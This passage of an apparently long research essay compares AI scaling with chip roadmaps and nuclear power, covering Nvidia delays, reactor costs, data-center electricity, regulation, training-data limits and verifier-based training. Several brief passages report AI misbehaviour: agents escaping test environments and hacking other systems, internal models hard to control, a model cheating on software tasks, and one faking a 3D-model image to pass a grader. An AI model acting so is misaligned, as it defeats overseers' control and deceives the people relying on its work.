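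Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no details. In its November results, Nvidia quoted its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying that the roadmap was on track, and announced that the first Rubin systems had shipped. Both statements could be true of the 2026 products, which use the existing cabinet and were not part of the reported delay. Shilov puts their revenue in that quarter at $20 billion. Because these products kept the old cabinet as a fixed interface, the new cabinet's delay did less damage.

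Suppliers' shares fell after the Kyber delay was reported. Ibiden, a Japanese maker of circuit boards, fell 8.4% in a day, and Kingboard Laminates, which supplies material for them, fell 12.6%, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI伺服器架構據報延期 輝達回應稱產品路線圖不變* (in Chinese). The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* adds that analysts attributed the falls mostly to profit-taking, not to weaker demand for AI. Even so, a supplier that had built a production line for Kyber would have to wait a year for most of its sales.

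Competitors may keep the wider industry on schedule, as Japanese memory makers did in the 1980s. In a report that includes rumours, Wccftech says AMD's rival MI500 platform is due around the second half of 2027 and expects it to use the same generation of stacked memory as Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. That would let memory makers invest in that generation without knowing which chip will sell better. But customers can't always switch quickly from Nvidia, because much of their software and many of their data centers are built around its systems.

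Relying on one company's plan is also risky because the company may get into trouble. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2026. Investors wondered whether Nvidia would withdraw its forecast of 70% revenue growth for the financial year ending in January 2028, but Kress raised it to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Nvidia's plans survived the first week after Huang's resignation, but it is too soon to tell whether the later chips will arrive on time.

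### What model developers keep to themselves

Model developers have a much weaker shared basis for planning than chipmakers did. They share some interfaces, such as the Model Context Protocol, but no open industry body lists the main unsolved problems in training and sets dates for solving them. The leading developers also publish far less about their methods than they did when the first scaling laws appeared.

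Chip makers guarded their manufacturing methods too, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference. They could still agree on a list of needs because they bought machines from the same suppliers and faced the same physical limits. An AI developer's list of needs would reveal much more. If a company said it needed a better way to train models on month-long tasks, its competitors would learn what it was working on and perhaps where it was weak.

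Model developers may also need a roadmap less than chip makers do. A chip maker can't use a finer printing process until other companies have supplied the machines and materials, whereas a model developer can try a new training method on chips it already owns. The main drawback of working separately is that several companies may use scarce compute on the same failed idea. Duplication is limited because researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and developers can learn some of what works from published open-weight models.

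Countries that compete can also cooperate. American chip makers started Sematech to catch up with Japan, and about a decade later Japanese experts were helping to write the international roadmap. AI developers in the United States and China have no similar arrangement for planning model development, and government rules on releasing models could make the timing of releases even harder to predict.

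Coordination is best in hardware, where independent firms partly invest to a common timetable. Chip and memory makers still have an international roadmap, and they can also plan around Nvidia's schedule and large orders. Data-center builders can follow Nvidia's schedule too, but they also depend on local power and construction, which Nvidia doesn't control. Model developers mostly plan alone, without a common timetable.

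The lack of a shared roadmap should count for less than a failure in cost or demand would, because chips improved for more than 20 years without a formal one. But chip makers began planning together once each generation depended on more techniques than any one company could manage. AI hardware may be reaching the same point, if one circuit board can delay Nvidia's most ambitious system by a year.

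## Electricity, construction and regulation compared with nuclear power

Even when Nvidia delivers on time, its chips need a building, a power supply and the consent of governments and neighbours. Nuclear power also depended on construction and consent. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) covers seven countries with 58% of all the power reactors ever built. Until the late 1960s, costs fell rapidly and utilities built reactors at an increasing rate. Costs then began to rise rapidly, and construction stalled.

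### Why reactors became more expensive

Transistors became about 42% cheaper with each doubling of total output. Economists call this percentage the learning rate. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% for 107 American reactors, meaning that new capacity became 2.15 times as expensive with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity.

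This average could hide progress if utilities kept switching to more ambitious designs, so the researchers looked separately at four standard designs, each with more than 8 gigawatts installed. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large reactor.) Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

Nuclear construction costs rose even in France, which had centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation, and built its reactors fairly quickly. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that reactors completed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as those of 1974, after adjusting for inflation. He called this "negative learning". In 2012, the French state auditor published better cost data, and *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used them to show that earlier studies had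 overestimated the increase. Later reactors did cost more, but builders learned from experience when they repeated the same size and type.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) argued that researchers had generalised from too few countries. Studies of the United States and France covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently get more expensive. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus describes the steepest increases as an American problem, linked to delays after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The institute, which he co-founded, campaigns for nuclear power.

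Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs, which leave out interest by pricing a plant as if it were built in one night. If a utility spends evenly throughout construction and pays 8% a year on its loans, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a plant that takes five years and 68% to one that takes twelve. Overnight costs therefore make plants in countries that build slowly look cheaper than they were. The critics also accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures.

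Reactor construction costs commonly rose, but not everywhere. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found stable costs in Japan from 1980 to 2011. Builders in China and South Korea have finished reactors faster than the global median, although few independent auditors have checked what those reactors cost.

American records give the clearest breakdown of nuclear construction costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues tracked 61 categories of cost for one Westinghouse reactor design from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost. People were doing far more of this supporting work to build the same reactor design.

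Much of this extra work came from rules that changed during construction. If a crew has already finished a wall when the regulator requires more space between safety cables, engineers have to plan a new route and check what else it affects, workers have to tear out finished work, and inspectors have to approve the replacement. Meanwhile, the utility pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. An official cost database in 1988 listed such rework among the causes, along with overcautious reactions to new rules and low morale. James McNerney, a co-author, had earlier modelled how redesigning one part of a technology can force changes in others. Reactors are especially prone to this because so many of their parts share the same crowded rooms.

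This made workers much less productive. From 1976 to 1987, the amount of steel they installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by half. In interviews, skilled workers said they could do nothing useful for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or because another crew was in the way.

Safety rules were only part of the reason nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety checks that interrupted work, another 30% to research and development, including a new design with a steel shell five times as thick, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. The split depends partly on their judgement, and the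 containment building accounted for only 3 to 4% of the whole plant's direct cost in 1976 and 1987.

Prefabrication didn't solve the problem either. Builders of the newest American reactors used factory-made modules but still had to weld them together and install pipes and cables on site. They placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. One of the two projects was abandoned after $9 billion had been spent, and by 2020 the estimated cost of the other had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

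### Small units and large sites

Costs tend to fall more slowly with experience for energy technologies with larger units, and reactors are an extreme case. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, which compared technologies whose units range from well under a watt to about a gigawatt. Large units can get cheaper per megawatt simply from their size, so the researchers also calculated learning rates from the number of units instead of total capacity. Unit size explained about a third of the variation in learning rates with both methods.

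Small units give their makers more practice, which explains the trend. A factory that makes a million solar panels can try a change on one batch and use it in the next, while a company that builds a reactor every few years may have lost half its experienced staff by the time it starts another. Other factors account for the remaining two thirds of the variation, and a few very bad performers, including nuclear power, probably make the trend look stronger than it is.

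AI chips are on the favourable side of this pattern. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that such processors account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centers. A one-gigawatt campus therefore holds about 400,000 of them. Even a company building its first campus would be installing chips that its supplier had already made in huge numbers.

A data center campus is large, but it doesn't have to carry a reactor's risk of cost overruns. Wilson and colleagues examined overruns in 350 electricity projects. Larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fuel-burning plants tended to be riskier, while larger solar and wind farms tended to be less risky, because they consist of many copies of a standard unit. Most of a data center also consists of copies, including its server cabinets, cooling units and often whole buildings. It can start earning money when the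 first building is ready, whereas a reactor produces no electricity until it is finished.

The power supply is much harder to standardise. Each site needs its own substations and transmission lines, and the local grid may need new equipment many kilometres away. A developer that has connected ten sites still has to negotiate with a different utility, different landowners and a different local government for the eleventh.

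### How much electricity AI needs

The world has enough electricity for AI at present. All data centers together used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. (A one-gigawatt plant produces a terawatt-hour in about six weeks.) Data centers' share was 1.7% of total world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. The agency expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of the total.

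AI accounts for most of the growth in data centers' electricity use. Use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. With chips becoming 29 to 40% more efficient each year, that much electricity would allow computing to grow 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, far less than the recent 2.6-fold. If the IEA is right, AI's growth in computing will slow markedly before 2030. The agency says bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely, but demand could exceed its projection after 2030 if suppliers remove them.

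National averages also don't show how much power AI needs in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that all AI data centers had a combined capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates that to about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Most countries can host a few large sites, but only the United States and China could easily host an industry of this size.

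The largest individual sites are growing faster than the total. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt has risen about 43% a year, close to the faster estimate for chips.

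In November 2026, the largest AI data center was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it could supply 1,037 megawatts to its computers, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. A record of only 2,263 would mean the doubling time had lengthened to about 16 months.

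That may be too pessimistic, since Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction has started, and someone could still build a larger one by 2028. The estimates are also rough, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

Developers could link several sites instead of building ever larger ones. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The sites would still need the same total power, but no single local grid would have to supply it all.

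### Why delay matters more than price

*The Epoch AI Brief* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported that companies can build a gigawatt data center in two years or less, whereas the newest American reactors took about a decade. The data center figure is approximate because Epoch AI estimates the start of construction from satellite images and permits, and estimates when a site reaches one gigawatt partly from its visible cooling equipment. But even with a large error, data centers would still be much faster to build than those reactors.

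Getting power often takes longer. Before connecting a new power plant or data center, a grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of electricity and whether the grid needs upgrades. Most operators handle requests in the order they arrive, so a project that is ready to build can wait behind one that will never be built. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

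Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, mostly from gas. But large gas turbines are scarce too, and the Dutch bank Rabobank reports delivery times of three to seven years.

| What a developer needs | Time |
|---|---|
| A finished gigawatt data center | 2 years or less |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | 4.6 years (median in 2023) |
| A large gas turbine | 3 to 7 years |
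| Fuel cells | About 90 days |

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, can be delivered quickly, but their electricity costs more than grid power. Rabobank puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour and grid power at $90 to $95.

Whether the higher price matters depends on electricity's share of the cost of running a chip. The B200 is a useful example:

1. The chip draws 1 kilowatt. Since processors use about 40% of a site's power, the site needs 2.5 kilowatts for each one.
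2. At $95 per megawatt-hour, that costs $0.24 an hour.
3. A chip that costs $40,000 and lasts five years costs $0.91 an hour, even if it never stops running.
4. If the rest of the server, the network, the building and the loans cost as much again, the total is $2.06 an hour, and electricity makes up about 12% of it.

That fits Rabobank's estimate that electricity makes up 10 to 15% of a data center's lifetime cost. The chip rented for $6.94 an hour in November 2026, and electricity was only 3.4% of that price. Even the most expensive on-site power would have raised the share to 5.9%.

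A delay costs far more than expensive electricity. At November's rents, a gigawatt site with 400,000 of these chips would earn about $67 million a day if it rented out all of them. Buying electricity at $165 instead of $95 would add about $610 million a year, or nine days of rent. Over five years, the extra cost would equal 46 days of rent, or three months if rents fell by half. Rent is revenue, not profit, and a developer may be able to use the chips elsewhere while it waits. Still, it makes sense to pay almost any realistic price for electricity to open a few months earlier.

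SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has tracked binding orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site power equipment for AI, including about 20 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026. The IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Part of the gap may come from spare equipment, since a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. Another part may come from projects that will be late or never finished. When the IEA checked satellite images of planned on-site gas projects in the United States, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

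More factories for turbines and transformers would shorten the waits, but building them is risky for manufacturers. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that, at normal profit margins, such a factory earns back its cost only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. If a manufacturer expanded to match and AI spending then fell, its new factory would sit idle. A shared roadmap could reduce this problem, or AI companies could solve it by paying in advance.

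Longer waits also slow growth, even if electricity doesn't run out. Epoch AI argues that companies increase their investment in stages and check the results of one stage before they commit to the next. If each stage is ten times larger than the last, computing grows tenfold a year when a stage takes one year, but only 3.2-fold a year when it takes two.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The cost figures support this for the next few years, because companies that can pay so much extra for electricity will usually find some. But money can't prevent every delay, and each further doubling in the size of the largest site needs more equipment from the same few suppliers.

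### Rules for building

In the 1970s, rising costs and studies of radiation and thermal pollution made nuclear construction a public controversy in the United States. Data centers have become controversial much faster, mainly over electricity, water, noise and the cost of new infrastructure. Chang (2026) reports in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that most data center bans and temporary halts since 2023 came in the first half of 2026. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. In *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, Ortiz (2026) counted at least 26 measures passed or proposed in the state between June and October.

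Voters largely agree with these restrictions. Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centers in 2026 by 4 November, and the side that wanted tighter control won 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Six days after the midterm elections, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its pause until June 2027.

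Despite their number, these measures have so far delayed few projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Many towns banned data centers when none were planned there. But cancellations are increasing. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026. Developers may also drop many projects that are not subject to a ban, because they are refused a permit, cannot get enough power or expect a long fight.

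The timing of the new rules is the most important difference from nuclear power. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that local and state governments increasingly set rules before anyone has proposed a project, and New York has paused new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, statewide. A developer that learns of a ban before it starts building loses the money it spent on planning and perhaps a deposit on the land, whereas a utility that learned of a new rule when its reactor was half finished had to tear out completed work. Early bans can therefore reduce how much companies build, but they don't by themselves make each site more expensive.

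Building elsewhere works only while enough places are willing to allow it. Companies will first use the best sites, which have spare power, a large gas pipeline or a strong grid nearby. If more states follow New York, developers will have to build where getting power takes longer, and local opposition will add to the delays that already limit construction.

### Rules for models

Governments have also begun to regulate the models themselves. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary system that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the system soon became less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.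 OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The European Union has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

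American state laws are milder. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours and fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The direct cost of these rules is small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

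Uncertainty about rules could cost AI developers more than complying with them. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. If that continues, a developer that waits 30 days for approval to release a finished model would have to charge 12 to 17% less for it, and one that waits six months would have to charge 55 to 68% less. Electricity from a reactor that opens six months late still sells for about the same price. The loss for AI developers would be smaller if a rule delayed all of them equally, because there would be fewer new models to push prices down.

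The public would probably support stricter rules. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls don't show what people would give up to slow AI down, and more than a billion people use it. Nuclear power never had users who chose it, because electricity from a reactor is the same as any other electricity.

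Developers may also slow down voluntarily. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

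These holds resemble what happened to nuclear power more closely than the local bans do, because they come after the company has spent the money. A developer that can't release a model earns no sales from it to pay for the next one. It can still use the model internally, such as to write code or improve cheaper models, although Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

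### What can change after release

The strongest reason to expect AI to avoid nuclear power's fate is that software is much easier to change. When regulators wanted a safer reactor, workers had to alter concrete and steel at each plant. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter once and update every copy it runs. Anthropic's two models were back after 19 days, faster than any reactor could have been taken out of service, checked and restarted.

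A company that can't build a data center in one county can also run the same model in another state, and most customers will never notice. Local opposition is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for power stations, which have to be connected to the people they serve. National and EU rules are harder to avoid, because developers can't easily replace markets as large as the United States or the European Union.

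But if a model has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, and a government may stop all of them at once, as the Commerce Department did. With open-weight models, however, nobody can recall or update the copies people have already downloaded. Regulators may therefore demand more proof of safety before release, which would make approval slower and more like licensing a reactor.

Being able to update a model everywhere overnight also helps only if the developer knows what to change. A filter can block a particular kind of request, but the employees who spoke to Axios described models that were hard to control in general. If no reliable fix exists, a hold could last much longer than 19 days.

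If data centers repeat the history of nuclear power, the size of the largest sites will most likely grow more slowly while the chips inside them keep getting cheaper. The first signs would be longer construction times and longer waits for power. A rise in the cost of each new site, adjusted for size, would be a worse sign, because it would mean that builders were failing to learn from repetition, as reactor builders failed to.

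Regulation of AI models depends heavily on whether there is a serious accident. American reactor costs were already rising before Three Mile Island, but construction workers' productivity dropped sharply in the year after it, and a long pause in new construction followed. AI developers can respond to new rules faster than utilities could, but they would still face them all at once, and hundreds of thousands of chips at each site would sit idle until developers had something they were allowed to run.

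## Whether training data runs short

Language models learned mostly from text that people had already written, and people write new text far too slowly to keep up with developers' growing use of it. Under the scaling laws, extra compute achieves much less without more text to go with it. Moore's law did not depend on a finite stock of past human work in this way, although each generation of chips took more engineers than the last.

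### How long the text lasts

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text and forecast when a single training run would use all of it. Their 2024 revision works roughly like this:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That makes about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, their median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.
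3. Between 10 and 40% of this text is good enough to train on.
4. Training on the same text several times is worth as much as having 3 to 5 times more of it.

With middle values for the last two steps, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in ln 40 / ln 2.4, or about 4.2 years. This agrees with the paper's median date of 2028, which has a range of 2026 to 2032. The date would be about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, which makes the finished models cheaper to run.

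Use of training data grows so fast that even large errors in the estimated stock change the date it runs out very little. A stock ten times larger would last only 2.6 years longer. The web grows by at most 10% a year, by the paper's estimate.

Developers rarely say how much text they use, so the best way to check the forecast is to estimate their use from compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best dataset size in tokens is √(20C/6), where C is the training compute in FLOP. If the largest runs in late 2026 use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the trend implies, they will need about 130 trillion tokens, or 290 trillion if developers train smaller models for longer. That is between a third and three quarters of the effective stock, so the forecast is still on course. Actual use is probably lower, because developers now spend part of their training compute on practice tasks instead of web text. But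 researchers already treat the shortage as real. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes natural sources of data as "being exhausted".

### Stretching the stock

The easiest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over a dataset are almost as good as new text, after which the gains fade quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how a developer should train with a fixed dataset and unlimited compute. Stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, allowed larger models and more passes. Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, brought further gains. Together, these methods needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. A single model an eighth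 of the ensemble's size kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

Those experiments used 200 million tokens, about 1/500,000 of the usable text on the web. The paper's scaling laws predict that the saving persists with more data, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale. The best recipe can also take too long. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that it can require so many sequential training steps that it becomes impractical under a deadline. More chips don't solve this because each step has to wait for the one before it, which is also why latency limits very large training runs.

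Filtering makes each remaining token more useful but leaves fewer of them. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best results came from keeping only about 10% of the raw web text. They expected modest gains from choosing data more carefully. Beren Millidge, however, argued in 2025 that cleaner, better-chosen data had produced most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If he is right, the number of tokens matters less than the forecast assumes.

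Other kinds of data would not delay the shortage for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens, and all the video to 1,350 trillion. Even if a model could learn as much about language and reasoning from each of those tokens as from a token of text, images and video would delay the shortage by only 1.6 years. Private messages and closed social networks would add another year and a half, but they belong to several rival companies, and training on them would seriously violate users' privacy.

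Copyright could also reduce the amount of training data that developers may legally use. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American copyright cases over AI, including eight in which he represents the plaintiffs. In September 2026, the US government filed a statement in one case supporting the developers' position that training is fair use. That support makes developers less likely to suddenly lose the use of most web text.

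Better use of repeated text would add 1.9 years if the 5.17-fold saving held at full scale. Together with images, video and private text, it would add less than five years. Each of these is a one-time gain, while the amount of data used for training keeps multiplying, so decades of progress would require a source of data that grows with demand.

### When models learn from their own output

Models can produce enough text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model's output contains the model's mistakes and leaves out much of what it never learned.

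Training each new model on the previous one's output can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the first model is a bell curve fitted to some data and each later model is a bell curve fitted to samples from the one before. A small sample tends to miss the rarest values, so the standard fitting formula slightly underestimates the spread. With 100 samples per generation, the variance falls by an average of 1% each time, leaving 37% after 100 generations. Eventually the curve shrinks to a single point. In a language model, unusual facts and phrasings would disappear first.

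The outcome depends on what else goes into the training data:

- **Only the previous model's output.** Collapse is inevitable, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), and usually shows within a few generations.
- **The original human data plus all earlier output.** Some studies find that the error levels off. Others find that collapse still happens, or that adding up the data only delays it.
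- **Enough human data in every generation.** Quality stays stable. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that regular additions of new human data prevent collapse.

Researchers disagree about the second case partly because they define collapse differently. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated output can end up worse than one trained on the human data alone. Its error can therefore stop growing and still be too high.

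A sudden collapse of frontier models is unlikely because developers can keep the human text they already have. But the experiments show that unchecked model-generated text is no substitute for new information, so it is not an easy solution to a data shortage. Web pages collected in future will also contain more of this text, often with nothing to distinguish it from human writing.

### A verifier in place of an author

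A model can learn from its own output when that output is checked. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The program, called a verifier or grader, might compare a number with the known answer, run a test on code or check each step of a formal proof.

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the verifier is reliable and the developer trains only on the successes, every example is correct even though the model is usually wrong. The new information comes from the verifier, so the training data can be better than the model that produced it. People still have to supply the task and the check, but not the solution. The method can also go beyond what people know, because a proof checker can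 confirm a proof that no one has written before.

An AI system can generate its own training data when its results can be checked automatically. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules of each game determined who won. OpenAI's o1 applied this method to mathematics and coding problems in 2024. After that, record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose more than twice as fast as before.

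More recent results fit the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that mathematical reasoning kept improving at a fixed amount of pre-training compute, unlike most of the other skills they tested. In coding, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rise from 32.4% to 49.1% on one test and from 56.3% to 69.9% on another over the previous version, about ten weeks older. Anthropic also says the model makes it faster to turn mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check, which would create more material for verifiers. Performance can also improve quickly in games, where the score is clear. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Developers keep their training methods secret, so the timing suggests the cause of these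 gains but doesn't prove it.

People have to keep making new training tasks to renew the supply. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy these tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2 to 3% of the time, because it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. One said a task might no longer be useful once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Better models therefore need harder tasks. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, says a typical training run uses each one only a couple of times.

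A verifier is also only as good as its check. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking as a top concern. In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing the task. A coding model, for example, might look up a future version of the program that already contains the fix. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. A flawed check can also reject correct solutions. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026, in Chinese) reports that OpenAI stopped using the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined had serious flaws.

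### Work without a clear check

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. A program can't easily tell whether a legal argument is persuasive or a research question is worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite their own tests of AI agents on open-ended research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

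Epoch AI found something similar when it tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two leading models scored an average of 65% in October 2026 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong tested newer models a few weeks later, and still none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

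The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026, in Chinese). Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The first four scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the rest from Anthropic's table.

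| Model | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In about a year, the best result went from 6 projects to about 99. Some of the gain came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety had given models better software and added a second agent to criticise drafts by the time it tested Fable 5. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project, three times the usual limit. But changes in the harness can hardly explain a 16-fold rise, especially since several models with access to modern harnesses scored only about half as high as Fable 5.2.

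Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the ratio of successes to failures rose 3.2-fold on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, but only 1.8- and 2.0-fold on the two coding tests. This is hard to reconcile with a gap that is widening in all open-ended work, because coding should then improve faster than freelance work. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and equal changes in the ratio need not be equally hard to achieve.

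Kapoor and colleagues may be right about research but wrong about much commissioned work. A freelance project comes with a brief and a client who can recognise a good result, even if no program can. Researchers also have to choose the question, and experts can disagree about whether the answer was worth having. By training on checkable tasks, the new models may also have learned general skills, such as noticing their own mistakes, that carry over to design or animation.

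Developers can try to make open-ended work checkable by having experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and asking a model to grade attempts against it. But the grader may accept work that humans would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it to match human judgements of older models. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while humans accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model itself. Training on that judge's scores would reward convincing fakes. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

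### What the tasks cost

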